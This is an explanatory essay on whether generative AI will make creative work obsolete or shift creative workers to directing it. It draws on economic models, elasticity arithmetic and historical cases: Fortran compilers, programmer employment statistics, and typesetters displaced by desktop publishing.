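# Will generative AI make creative work obsolete or move creative workers up a level?

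## The two arguments and what each assumes

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code from a request, or prompt, written in ordinary language. Within seconds or minutes, they return the kind of work that clients have long paid illustrators, designers, composers and programmers to do. People in and around those trades disagree about how this will affect creative work. Some expect a repeat of the 1950s, when, as they tell it, compilers such as Fortran took over the writing of machine instructions and left programmers free to work on larger problems. Others expect that clients who can get a finished picture by asking for it will stop paying people to make one.

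Both camps rely on a distinction between two parts of creative work, execution and direction. Execution means carrying out the work once somebody has decided what it should be, for example by drawing, typesetting or writing code. Direction means deciding what the work should be, judging the results and taking responsibility for them. An illustrator making a book cover directs when she chooses the scene, rejects two sketches and defends the third to the publisher, and she executes when she draws and colours it. In practice the two overlap, since many illustrators find out what a picture should be by drawing it. The illustrator charges one fee for both, and nobody needs to know how much of it pays for the drawing as long as she has to draw every cover herself, but clients who can get the drawing from a machine have a reason to ask.

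The moving-up argument is that tools which take over execution shift skilled workers to directing the work and do not eliminate them. The removal argument is that generating work from a prompt removes the need for trained practitioners.

### Power tools and lost jobs

In early April 2025 Microsoft released a demonstration in which a model generated every frame of a playable imitation of Quake II, a 1997 shooting game. Microsoft presented it as research, and TechSpot (2025) reported that it had many faults. An X user with the handle Quake Dad called it disgusting. Part of the objection was that the industry was already laying people off and a fully generative game "makes it harder for devs to get jobs" (quoted in Techdirt's *John Carmack*).

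John Carmack, the programmer who co-created Quake, took the complaint to be that AI makes the skills of programmers, artists and designers trivial. For his first games, he had worked out the processor's numeric instructions by hand, and had drawn characters on graph paper and turned the squares into digits. In a post, most of which Willison (2025) reproduces, he wrote that progress had made that work "as irrelevant as chariot wheel maintenance". He considered building "power tools" central to everything computers had achieved. Taylor's *(P)UGC* also quotes him as saying that game engines, the ready-made software on which studios now build, had "radically expanded the range of people involved in game dev", even though they made the systems engineering he loved matter less.

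Carmack expected the same of AI. It would let the best people reach further, small teams do more, and people who had never made games start making them. He granted that a prompt would one day produce a whole playable game, but thought that dedicated teams would still make far better ones. He did not predict what would happen to employment. Game development could go the way of farming, where labour-saving machines let a tiny part of the old workforce feed everybody, or the way of social media, where people run creative businesses of every size. In either case, he thought that refusing power tools because they take jobs was "not a winning strategy".

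Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which makes the Unreal game engine, was more hopeful. He placed AI in a line with high-level programming languages and paint programs and expected opportunities to grow for everyone. When some people feared that companies would make the same products with fewer staff, he replied, as Techdirt reported, that competition would drive companies to make the best work the new tools allow, which "tends to mean more jobs". In July 2025, in a remark that Willison also saved, he compared the change to "replacing shovels with bulldozers" and said that businesses would need people to do it. But one bulldozer driver does the digging of many people with shovels, so the number of diggers depends on how much more digging customers order.

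Carmack's and Sweeney's accounts are good evidence that a person can lose a hard-won skill to software and do very well afterwards. But we can't tell much from them about how often that happens, because nobody asks the people who lost the skill and left the trade.

Investors had put the removal argument bluntly two and a half years earlier. In *Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated*, written for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) predicted that AI would replace artists "long before" it replaced programmers. Their main reason was that a program has to work, so somebody has to check generated code, and they estimated that checking code takes nearly as much effort as writing it. They thought GitHub's code-suggestion tool, Copilot, had at most doubled programmers' output, about the same gain as from earlier improvements in programming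 languages. A picture, by contrast, mostly has to please, and "anyone who can type" could have one in minutes.

They supported this with a cost comparison. One of them trained an image model on a few dozen photographs of himself for about 50 cents, after which each new portrait cost about a tenth of a cent in computing. A hypothetical artist who made a custom photorealistic image in one hour for $10 would cost ten thousand times as much. They thought the real gap was wider, since most commissions take days and cost hundreds of dollars or more.

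The cost figures are hard to dispute. The claim about correctness is weaker, for both illustration and programming. An illustration for a blog post only has to please, but a character in a picture book has to have the same face on every page, and a package design has to carry the right text. Programmers have since gained coding agents, generative models that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. These agents reduce the checking that the ranking of the two trades was based on. Appenzeller and colleagues also hedged more in the essay than in its headline. They expected artists to adopt the models as tools, acknowledged that the tools need some supervision, and declined to predict exactly what would happen to the creative industries. Their firm invests in software companies, and the essay ends with encouragement for founders.

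### Four meanings of "obsolete"

Carmack wrote about a skill and Quake Dad about jobs, so both could be right. The word "obsolete" covers at least four outcomes, which in practice don't always occur together.

A skill can lose its value, as happened with assembling code by hand and knowing a city's streets. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, told MIT Sloan that taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets had set them apart until satellite navigation automated it. Yet the number of taxi drivers rose by 249% between 2000 and 2020, while wages stagnated, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025).

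Carmack's farming comparison describes how an occupation can shrink. The workers who remain may be better off than before, and output may be enormous.

The people now in a trade can lose their careers, whatever happens to the trade. Thompson and the economist David Autor, also of MIT, make this point about new kinds of work in general in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). They write that new expertise "typically benefits different workers" from those whose expertise has lost its value, and that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers. Factories put handloom weavers out of business quickly after 1815, they add, but working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising.

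Finally, the role of artist can pass to other people. Appenzeller and colleagues observed that new tools tend to widen the definition of art and let in new kinds of artist, and they identified the newcomers as "systems builders", meaning people who make software. In that sense their title is accurate, because art can flourish even while every working illustrator looks for another job.

### What has to be true for people to move up

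The economics writer Noah Smith and an AI researcher who uses the pen name roon gave the moving-up argument its general form in *Generative AI*. They argued that machines take over tasks but seldom whole jobs. A metalworker in the 1700s spent much of the day beating metal into shape with hand tools. Two centuries later, metalworkers spent much of the day directing machines that did this work, and they shaped far more metal. Smith and roon expected artists to work in a "sandwich," in which a person has an idea and writes a prompt, the model generates several versions, and the person picks one and edits it.

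For illustrators to do as well out of this as the metalworkers in the story, four things have to hold.

1. The tool takes only execution and leaves direction to people.
2. Clients buy much larger amounts of the work once it is cheaper.
3. The people who used to execute have the skills to direct.
4. The tool does not go on to take over direction as well.

According to the removal argument, generative AI takes over creative decisions as well as execution. A client can get a finished picture by typing a line and picking one result from a dozen, with no trained person directing the work. The model sets the composition, light and style. A milder version of the argument is that somebody still has to choose, but the client can do it. Practitioners may then be skilled at directing and still not be paid for it.

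Supporters of the removal argument can accept that clients will buy far more of what has become cheap. Appenzeller and colleagues expected a huge number of new images, but not many paid hours for artists. Someone who finds today's tools clumsy can still hold the removal argument as a forecast if they expect the tools to go beyond execution.

The assumption that people who execute creative work can also direct it is reasonable up to a point. Someone who has drawn a thousand hands will notice a badly drawn one. But directing also means talking to clients, judging work in styles one would never use, and taking the blame when something goes wrong. One director can also oversee a lot of machine output, so there may be fewer directing jobs than people able to do them. Beginners have a separate problem, because they learn their trade through simpler paid jobs, which are the ones a tool can do soonest.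 Autor and Thompson note that firms cannot all hire only people who gained their experience at other firms. They expect substitutes for entry-level work to appear, modeled on apprenticeships, medical residencies and flight simulators, some of which pay nothing or charge the learner.

Chess is a reason not to assume that AI tools will stop at execution. For a short time, teams of a human and a machine, known as centaurs, beat both humans and machines playing alone, and the same happened in Go. Then the machines improved until the human partner added nothing. Autor and Thompson use this history to ask which current partnerships between people and AI will last and which are a stage on the way to full automation.

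Noah and roon use the theory of comparative advantage to argue that people will still have work even if AI does everything better. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because his time is worth more elsewhere. Computing power is also limited, so AI will go where it is most valuable and leave the rest to people. This is good reason to expect that people in general will find some paid work, but little reason to expect that illustrators in particular will keep theirs. If a picture takes a tenth of a cent of computing, limits on computing power will not send much picture-making back to people. The argument also doesn't guarantee any particular level of pay, which Noah and roon say depends on how different the machine's abilities are from ours.

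### How many hours cheaper pictures buy

The assumption about demand is the one we can examine with arithmetic. If a generative model cuts the time an illustrator needs for a picture from ten hours to two, and the hourly rate stays the same, the price falls to a fifth.

What happens to the total hours depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to a change in price. Above 1, total spending rises when the price falls. If the elasticity has a constant value e, then cutting the price to a fifth multiplies the number of pictures sold by 5^e. Each picture needs a fifth of the old hours. Total paid hours therefore change by the factor 5^e ÷ 5, or 5^(e−1). For a market that starts at 1,000 pictures and 10,000 hours a year:

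| Elasticity e | Pictures sold | Paid hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,236 | 4,472 | × 0.45 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | 11,180 | 22,361 | × 2.24 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, clients buy more than twice as many pictures as before, but illustrators still lose more than half their hours. Growth in the number of images is therefore not evidence of more work for the people who make them. Carmack's farming example fits the top row of the table, while Sweeney's hopes require something like the bottom row. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), gives the same condition in general terms, that higher productivity can raise employment when consumers respond to lower prices by buying much more.

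The formula makes the optimists' case look a little stronger than it is, because real elasticities do not stay constant over a fivefold fall in price. A magazine, for example, has only so many pages, so demand may rise sharply after the first price cut and hardly at all after the third. Nobody can predict the later response from the earlier one.

The table's figures also depend on clients continuing to hire illustrators. A client who makes a picture without an illustrator buys no hours. If clients make a share s of the pictures themselves, the factor becomes (1 − s) × 5^(e−1). At an elasticity of 1.5, clients can make about 55% of the pictures before illustrators have fewer paid hours than they started with. If clients make 80%, paid hours fall to 45% of the old level, the same loss as at an elasticity of 0.5 with no self-service. At an elasticity of 1, any self-service leaves illustrators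 with fewer paid hours than they started with.

Some of the pictures clients make fall outside that share. Jon Murphy, writing for Econlib in August 2025, had ChatGPT draw a cartoon of his bowling team, and no artist lost a commission because he would never have paid for one. Murphy expected the market to split. Trivial pictures would multiply without taking anyone's job, people would probably keep most of the valuable commissions, and the losses would fall on artists near the dividing line, though he could not say how many there were. When a reader asked what happens if AI comes to do the valuable work too, Murphy answered that the models are hard to talk to and do not really understand what a client wants. His answer depends on the limits of the models he had used, so he was in effect assuming that AI will not take over direction.

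### Which tasks the machine takes

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) is the economic work that bears most directly on both arguments. It presents a model and a large statistical test. The model treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others, and a worker must be able to do every task that no machine does. If a machine takes over the simpler tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people qualify for it, and those who do can spend their time on the work that few others can do, so pay tends to rise and employment to fall. If the machine takes over the expert tasks instead, more people can enter the occupation, and pay falls.

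Their main example is two kinds of American clerk who both did routine work that computers could take over. Pay is hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic bookkeeping and left them the awkward reconciliations. Their numbers fell by 32% and their pay rose by 39%. It also took over inventory clerks' stock tracking and price calculations, which had needed training, and left them the counting and shelving. Their numbers rose by 175% and their pay fell by 13%. Proofreaders, whose work is closer to the creative trades, fared like the accounting clerks. "Proofreading used to mean spell-checking," Autor said in a talk that Stanford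 HAI reported. "Now it's about helping people write." The proofreaders who stayed moved up and were paid more, but there were fewer jobs.

To see whether the pattern held generally, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018, and scored each task by how rare and specialised its vocabulary was. A rise of one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) in the expertise an occupation demanded was associated with about 18% higher pay. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations over a decade was associated with about 5% fewer workers, holding the number of tasks constant. Taken alone, the change in expertise accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation between occupations in pay growth and 2.3% of the variation in employment growth, so it is a weak guide to what will happen in any one occupation.

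The model also makes two of the moving-up argument's assumptions. The first is that demand for every occupation's output is elastic, with an elasticity above 1. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that in their own example, the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because cheaper accounting had satisfied demand, not because fewer people qualified. The second is that every occupation has some tasks that no machine can do. Telephone operators, textile machine operators and two other groups did not fit this assumption. Their employment collapsed, and Autor and Thompson concede that these cases run counter to the model. Trade with other countries probably contributed to some of these collapses, but they are the closest cases in the data to what the removal argument predicts.

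In the model, moving up and losing out are stages of one process, in which machines take on progressively harder tasks. An occupation's workers can gain while machines take over the easier parts of their job. Once machines can do the hardest part, anybody can do what remains, and pay drops to the level of unskilled work. Autor stressed that his data stop in 2018, before ChatGPT, and that nobody yet knows which tasks AI will take.

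The framework does give a sharper question to ask about each creative trade, which is whether AI has taken over the expert part of the job or the supporting part. The answer can differ between two people who use the same tool. Autor and Thompson use programmers as their example in a 2026 essay. A senior engineer's expertise is in designing the system, so a model that writes the routine code makes her time more valuable. For a junior engineer, writing routine code is the expertise that got him hired. They predict lower pay at the entry level and possibly more people entering, including some who know what they want to build but lack the technical training. The question is harder for illustrators. If drawing was the expert part of the job and choosing was the part anyone could do, the prediction is that more people will make pictures for money, at lower rates. That is neither the promotion that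 one side promises nor the disappearance that the other expects.

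## Compilers: from machine code to Fortran

Programmers are the usual example of workers who benefited from handing execution to a machine. John Backus led the IBM team that built Fortran, a system for turning formulas into machine instructions. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalled that almost all programmers before 1954 wrote in machine language, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out, or in assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. Each addition, and each transfer of a number between storage locations, needed its own instruction.

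Programmers spent much of their effort working around the machines' limits. Many machines had no circuits for arithmetic with fractional numbers or for stepping through a list, so programmers had to build both out of simpler instructions. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus described an IBM machine of about 1948 to 1952 that could store only 150 words (a word holds one number or instruction). Its users punched instructions into paper tape and glued the ends together to make a loop. On one job, an error kept appearing and disappearing because somebody had glued the tape with a twist in it, which made the machine read each number backwards on every second pass.

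Backus remembered this work as fun, but he also called it "a black art", because there were few general principles and each programmer started every problem from nothing. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957), Backus, Beeber and colleagues put preparing a problem at about two-thirds of the cost of solving it on a large computer. Working out the general plan was often a small job next to coding it, so coding took most of a programmer's day. Machines were also getting cheaper, while programmers were not.

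A compiler is a program that does this coding for the programmer. It translates statements in a notation that suits people, which in Fortran looks like algebra, into machine instructions. The programmer still chooses the formula, the order of the main steps and when the calculation should stop, while the compiler works out which instructions to use and where to store intermediate results. Fortran's compiler had about 25,000 instructions and took 18 person-years to write. IBM distributed it to users of its 704 computer in April 1957.

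### The "priesthood"

Many experienced programmers did not believe that a machine could write efficient programs, because they thought this took invention, which could not be mechanised. Backus called these programmers a "priesthood". He wrote that they welcomed small aids for clerical drudgery but met plans to open programming to more people with "hostility and derision".

Backus was not neutral, since these people had ignored his project. In the same essay he warned against trusting participants' memories, including his own. For years he had told people that a demonstration at MIT gave his group the idea of using algebra, until he saw a letter he had written in 1954 and realised that the group had started earlier. But he also quoted a 1954 paper in which J. H. Brown and John W. Carr reported that many professional users strongly opposed even the use of decimal numbers.

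The doubters had reasons, since the automatic systems they knew slowed a computer down five- or tenfold, and promoters had talked about clumsy clerical programs as if these almost understood the user. The 704 made the problem harder because it did fractional arithmetic ten times faster than earlier machines, exposing waste that slow arithmetic had hidden. Backus believed that users might reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, and his team put speed ahead of the design of the language.

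The first fragments of compiled code astonished the people who had written the compiler, because it had rearranged calculations in ways that "we would not have thought to make as programmers ourselves". Users later found that Fortran programs ran at about the speed of hand-coded ones. The programmers who had doubted compilers were wrong to think that a machine could not match them at writing efficient code, the part of the job they were proudest of. This is a problem for the moving-up argument if it depends on the claim that machines take only the dull work.

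### What Fortran saved

The best-known figures come from one job described in the 1957 paper. A programmer took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual and wrote a program of 47 Fortran statements in four hours. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The first run gave wrong results. He found the mistake in one of his statements, corrected it and recompiled, and the program worked. He estimated that coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown amount of time to find errors.

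Backus and colleagues admitted that a single example chosen by a system's developers seldom measures its usefulness. Theirs was probably more favorable than typical use. It produced about 21 instructions per statement, whereas Backus, in *Automatic Programming* (1958), reported an average of 7 for experienced users, though his average excluded ready-made subroutines.

The 1958 report is better evidence. Of 26 installations that answered a survey that April, over half used Fortran for more than half of their problems. By then some sixty installations could run Fortran, and Backus cited recent reports that it produced more than half of their machine instructions. The Service Bureau Corporation, a contract programming firm, kept careful records of jobs done with and without Fortran. Its average cost per working instruction was about a quarter as high with Fortran. That is one firm's experience,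 and most installations could not provide accurate costs.

Fortran's savings did not guarantee that programmers would have as much work as before. Programming and debugging by hand made up between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem. If Fortran cut that part to a quarter, the whole cost fell by 38% to 56%. But if programmers' hours per problem also fell to a quarter, customers had to bring four times as many problems to keep total hours the same. For a price cut of that size, demand needed an elasticity of about 1.7 to 3. An elasticity just above 1 would not have been enough, because labour per problem fell further than the price. The same holds for any creative product in which labour is only part of the cost, such as a printed book.

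Demand did grow, partly because computing kept getting cheaper, which was not due to compilers. But compilers did make new kinds of programs practical. By 1958 John McCarthy at MIT was writing a chess program in Fortran, and two IBM researchers were writing one to prove theorems in geometry. They expected the geometry program to need 3,000 to 4,800 statements, which would become about 16,000 instructions. Some of these users felt that writing such programs would be virtually impossible if they also had to worry about machine code.

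Professional coders did not get all of the new work. Backus also wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs for the 704, which comes close to arguing for the removal of the "priesthood" of professional coders. The trade was also young enough for outsiders to rise quickly. IBM hired Robert Nelson as a technical typist, and he became one of the two designers of the compiler's most admired section and later an IBM Fellow.

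### Programmers and developers

Nobody can say exactly how many programmers there were when Fortran appeared. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics began tracking them only in 1972, according to The Computer Boys' blog post *How many programmers are there?*. *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted to its lowest* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the government's household survey counted over 300,000 in 1980 and more than 700,000 at the peak in the early 2000s. The number of programmers therefore rose for at least two decades when compilers were already in common use, then fell by about half.

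A second survey, this one of employers, treats computer programmers and software developers as separate occupations. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, programmers write and test code, working "from specifications drawn up by software developers or other individuals", while developers analyse what users need and design the software as well as building it. The division is roughly between execution and direction, though many developers also write code and some programmers help with design.

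The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the bureau's figures for 2000, 2001, 2003 and May 2022. In the early years the bureau called developers "software engineers" and counted them in two groups, which the table adds together.

| | Computer programmers | Software engineers or developers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 528,600 | 496,630 | 1,025,230 |
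| 2000 | 530,730 | 639,250 | 1,169,980 |
| 2001 | 501,550 | 623,210 | 1,124,760 |
| 2003 | 431,640 | 677,900 | 1,109,540 |
| 2022 | 132,740 | 1,534,790 | 1,667,530 |

Over 23 years the number of programmers fell by three-quarters while the number of developers tripled, and their combined number grew by 63%. Programmers earned about 17% less than software engineers in 1999 and 23% less than developers in 2022, when programmers averaged $102,790 and developers $132,930. The bureau expects the number of programmer jobs to fall another 6% between 2024 and 2034.

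Some of this is relabelling. The number of software engineers rose by 29% between 1999 and 2000, which is hard to attribute to hiring alone, even in a boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had adopted a new list of occupations in 1999, and it revised the list again after 2010. Each year's figures also combine three years of surveys, which limits their use for comparisons over time, as the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledge. The Computer Boys' post attributes the fall after 2000 largely to this kind of reclassification.

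The 2022 list has separate lines for software testers, web developers and web designers, which the 1999 list lacks. Adding all three groups to the 2022 programmers gives about 515,000, almost the 1999 figure. This is only a rough bound on the effect, because surely not all of them would have been "programmers" in 1999, and it leaves out programmers who were simply retitled developers. Still, the fall of three-quarters may overstate the loss of coding jobs by a lot. The growth in developers is more certain. Applications developers alone, one of the two old developer groups, went from 287,600 in 1999 to 903,160 in May 2018.

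The figures count jobs rather than track people, so they cannot show whether the programmers moved up. The years after the dot-com crash suggest that many did not, at least not at once. Between 2000 and 2003, the number of programming jobs fell by about 99,000, while the number of software engineering jobs rose by about 39,000. Even if former programmers had filled every added engineering job, about 60,000 would have had to find other work. Compilers cannot have caused the decline, since programmers had been using them for forty years. The lost jobs consisted of coding to other people's specifications, in languages that had originally been introduced to save labour.

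### One line of Fortran and one image prompt

Backus and colleagues opened their description of the language with a program one statement long:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

The two asterisks mean "to the power of" and SQRTF takes a square root. The statement calculates one solution of the equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0 and stores it under the name ROOT. If A = 1, B = 6 and C = 5, then half of B is 3, and 3 squared is 9. Subtracting A times C leaves 4, whose square root is 2. Adding −3 gives −1, and dividing by A leaves −1, which solves the equation.

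The compiler has some freedom in how it does the calculation. Here it works out B/2.0 once instead of twice, and squares it by multiplying, which is faster than using the general routine for powers. A different compiler might do neither, but both compiled programs would give −1, apart from rounding, and anyone could check that by hand. The programmer has decided everything that affects the answer, including things he may have overlooked. If A is zero, the program will try to divide by zero, because his formula divides by A.

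The image prompt "a lighthouse keeper reading a letter at dusk, in the style of a children's picture book" specifies a person, an object, a time of day and a general style. It leaves open the keeper's age, where the keeper is sitting, how close the viewer is, which colours dominate, and whether the letter brings good news. If there were only ten such choices with four sensible options each, 4¹⁰, or about a million, different pictures would fit the prompt equally well. The model produces one of them, and usually a different one the next time.

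So a compiler can vary how it reaches a result that the programmer has fixed, while an image model can vary the result itself. No one can check the keeper's expression against the prompt, because the prompt doesn't specify one. An illustrator given the same brief would have chosen an expression, perhaps after asking the publisher what the letter says. This fits the removal argument, because the model has supplied part of the direction.

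This weakens the compiler as a precedent for prompts, but how much depends on the user. Someone who adds a page of detail, a sketch and several reference pictures, and rejects forty results, has made most of the open choices and is working rather like a programmer with a better language. The removal argument is strongest for a client who needs any pleasant picture of a lighthouse, because that client loses nothing by leaving the open choices to the model.

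### Dijkstra's objection

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought it a mistake even to want machines that take instructions in ordinary language. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he argued that communicating across an interface is itself work, so a bad interface can add to the load on both sides. He therefore rejected the idea that such machines would make life easier for people simply by carrying more of the burden, since the total amount of work is not fixed.

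His main evidence was the history of mathematics. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that progress came only when people such as Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz designed symbols. Formal symbols obey a few simple rules that exclude a great deal of nonsense, and they let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. He said the "naturalness" of ordinary language came down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

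Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use, and guessed that people starting with only ordinary language might need a few thousand years to develop a good enough formal system. Both guesses were wrong, since coding agents now turn ordinary requests into working programs. But the agents do this by writing formal code, which a computer can run and test, so the formal symbols Dijkstra defended are still in use one level down. Part of his argument still applies to the request, which can be ambiguous. "Give regular customers a discount" sounds clear but leaves open who counts as regular. If the user doesn't decide, the agent will, and the program may run perfectly while following a rule that nobody knows about.

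The objection is weaker for pictures. Publishers have always briefed illustrators in ordinary language, and picture books never had a formal notation. Vague briefs worked because illustrators asked questions and showed sketches. Someone who prompts a model without a trained person's help has to notice the vagueness alone, usually when they dislike a result.

### Brooks's two kinds of difficulty

Seven years later the American computer scientist Fred Brooks asked how much of the difficulty of programming a tool could remove. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties into essential ones, which come from the data, rules and exceptions that make up a piece of software, and accidental ones, which come from the means of expressing it, such as machine code. High-level languages like Fortran had reduced the accidental difficulties, and most observers credited them with at least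 a fivefold gain in productivity. But such tools can remove only accidental difficulties. If these take up half of all effort, removing them doubles output, and a tenfold gain requires that they take up nine-tenths. Brooks believed that by 1986 they took up much less.

He wrote, "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." This is the most rigorous form of the moving-up argument, and we can use it to estimate how generative models will affect a trade by finding out what share of working hours goes to deciding. An illustrator who spends nine hours drawing for every hour of deciding could produce ten times as many pictures if a model did all the drawing.

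Brooks did not foresee a tool that would help make the decisions in programming. He accepted that a program could generate other programs from a statement of the problem alone in narrow fields such as sorting, where a few numbers describe the task and experts know which method suits which case. He found it hard to imagine how this could extend to ordinary software. Coding agents now choose the method as well as write the code for ordinary software, which removes one support of his argument.

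Another argument holds up better. Brooks wrote that "the clients do not know what they want" and thought they could not fully specify a modern program until they had tried some versions of it. He therefore recommended quick prototypes, with a software engineer drawing out the requirements over many rounds. Generative models make prototypes nearly free, which helps that engineer but also lets clients go through the rounds alone. Which happens more often depends on clients' patience and how much harm a mistake would do, which Brooks's distinction does not cover.

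Brooks described what buyers do when a rough substitute becomes cheap. In 1960 the owner of a $2 million computer would pay another $250,000 for a payroll program made to fit the firm. By the 1980s the owner of a $50,000 office machine could not consider spending that much, and changed the firm's payroll procedures to suit a ready-made package. Brooks thought the packages had improved only a little and the buyers had adjusted their wants to the price. A publisher may likewise stop insisting on a particular lighthouse keeper and take the one that the model produces. Illustrators would be worse off than the programmers were, though, because programmers got some of the work back by writing the packages, while nobody has to draw the generated keeper.

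## Desktop publishing: typesetters and graphic designers

Programmers who lost coding work to better tools could at least look for another job in software, but when computers took over typesetting, most of the work moved to a different trade. Typesetters arranged text in a chosen typeface and size for printing, and people had earned a living this way since the fifteenth century. Desktop publishing, which means laying out print-ready pages on a personal computer, let typesetters' customers do this work themselves.

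### A page before 1985

Around 1980 a page usually went through four stages. A designer drew the layout and marked it with instructions for the type. A typesetting firm set the text and sent it back on high-quality paper. A paste-up artist cut the paper apart and glued the pieces into position, though some typesetting firms did this themselves. Prepress workers then photographed the finished layout and made film, proofs and printing plates.

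Harvey Levenson, who started working in New York in 1961, described paste-up in a comment on WhatTheyThink, a news site for the printing trade. He waited for bicycle messengers to bring envelopes of type. For jewellery catalogues he cut out the number and price of every item, set in type a twelfth of an inch high, and stuck them down with rubber cement. If the knife slipped, he had to order the type again.

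Typesetters charged designers for changes at every stage. According to CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* (2006), some older typographers admitted privately that customers' alterations made up half their billings and were the most profitable part of the business.

### One desk

Apple launched the Macintosh, a desktop computer, in 1984. In 1985 Aldus released PageMaker, a program for arranging text and pictures on the Macintosh's screen. PostScript, Adobe's language for describing pages to a printer, let designers print the same file on different machines. They could check a page on Apple's LaserWriter, an office printer that printed 300 dots to the inch, and then send the file to a professional machine that printed 1,200.

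The printing historian Frank Romano, who attended the launch, recalled in WhatTheyThink in 2011 that he sat near the owners of a chain of copy shops. They imagined designers all along San Francisco's Market Street making their own pages and sending in disks for final output, which is roughly what happened.

In 1985 the president of the typographers' association challenged Apple, arguing that desktop type did not look professional. Terri Horvath recalled about ten years later, in *Desktop publishing matures*, that most designers and printers had also scoffed at first but had since realised that they had to learn desktop publishing.

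The critics had a point about quality, but Romano remembers that designers who used to cover proofs with corrections "suddenly lowered their standards" once they set the type themselves. Unlike Fortran, desktop publishing did not have to be nearly as good as the work it replaced, because it saved designers the typesetter's bill and the wait for the messenger. One large New York advertising agency told an interviewer in 1990 that it had saved $100,000 on typesetting in the first year. Later programs such as QuarkXPress and InDesign had much of the quality the early ones lacked.

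### What happened to the typesetters

The United States had more than 4,000 typesetting services at their peak around 1990, according to WhatTheyThink. They had already lost the income from typing in text when customers began to use word processors, and they then lost the layout work to desktop publishing. Romano writes that only a few firms remained by 1995.

Typesetting declined more slowly than it seemed to people in the trade. The US Census Bureau's *1997 Economic Census* still counted 2,069 typesetting establishments with 27,755 employees. Typesetting firms had employed about 37,600 people in 1987, so they lost roughly a quarter of their jobs in ten years.

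Over a longer period the losses were much worse. Webb (2008), who analysed industry statistics for the printing trade, compared employment in 1987 and 2008. These are his figures, as published in WhatTheyThink:

| | 1987 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of prepress firms (typesetters, colour separators, platemakers) | 70,000 | 25,000 |
| Employees of graphic design firms | 52,000 | 73,000 |
| Freelance graphic designers | 4,000 | 90,000 |

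The 1997 census counted 52,697 jobs in typesetting and platemaking combined. If the census and Webb covered roughly the same firms, prepress lost about 17,000 jobs in the first decade and 28,000 in the second. Desktop publishing cannot explain all of the later losses, because by then printers were also buying machines that made plates directly from computer files. Still, most of PageMaker's effect on typesetters came after its first three or four years, and capable image generators have existed for about that long.

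Pete Masterson managed Recorder Typesetting, a San Francisco book typesetter, in its last months in 1991. The firm paid $50,000 a year to maintain its typesetting system. Masterson brought in his own Macintosh and set a whole book on it to prove that the firm could switch. Then a client that provided a quarter of the firm's revenue moved the work in-house, and within weeks the firm closed. Masterson moved up by becoming a freelance book designer. But he was a manager who already knew the new software, so he was better placed than most.

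James Bessen, a Boston University economist who wrote desktop publishing software in the 1980s, says in Boston University School of Law's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020) that many typesetters "were able to pick up computer skills so they could become desktop ...". The new occupation took in some of them, but it was small and has since shrunk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 34,280 desktop publishers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, but only 7,090 in May 2020. Official projections show the occupation shrinking by another 12.4% over the next decade, according to Adobe (2026).

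These jobs also involved little direction. The bureau describes desktop publishers as people who use software to format text and graphics, which is execution with a newer tool. Typesetters who retrained had moved to work at the same level, doing a task that designers and office staff were learning to do themselves.

### What the union tried

Typesetters had one of the strongest unions in the United States, the International Typographical Union. It had already survived the Linotype, a machine introduced in 1886 that did its members' work by casting whole lines of type from molten metal. The union's newspaper at first reassured readers that the results were poor, but in 1892 the union signed a contract with the New York Tribune that gave it control of the machines there. Thousands of older hand typesetters still lost their work. But the amount of printing grew, and the union grew with it because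 publishers needed its members to bring out a newspaper.

Employers kept looking for ways around this. In 1947 the union began a strike against Chicago's newspapers that lasted nearly two years, and the Chicago Tribune had clerical staff set the paper on special typewriters. The Tribune kept publishing, though its pages looked uneven and one of them carried the famously wrong headline "Dewey Defeats Truman".

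From the 1960s the union accepted new machines in return for protection for workers who already had jobs. In 1964 its New York branch let publishers run typesetting machines from punched tape if they paid all the savings into a fund for workers the machines would displace. Other agreements protected pensions. These were good terms for existing members, but they left the union with nothing to bargain over once those members retired. Meanwhile, new shops with photographic typesetting machines were hiring women at a fraction of the union wage, and the union decided not to organise them.

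In *As the Ink Fades*, the design scholar Dakota Brown interviewed Michael Neuschatz, a typesetter and shop steward in the early 1970s. Neuschatz thought much of the damage to the union came from adapting more slowly than the employers. The dates support his view, because the union dissolved in 1986, when PageMaker was about a year old, so desktop publishing can't have defeated it.

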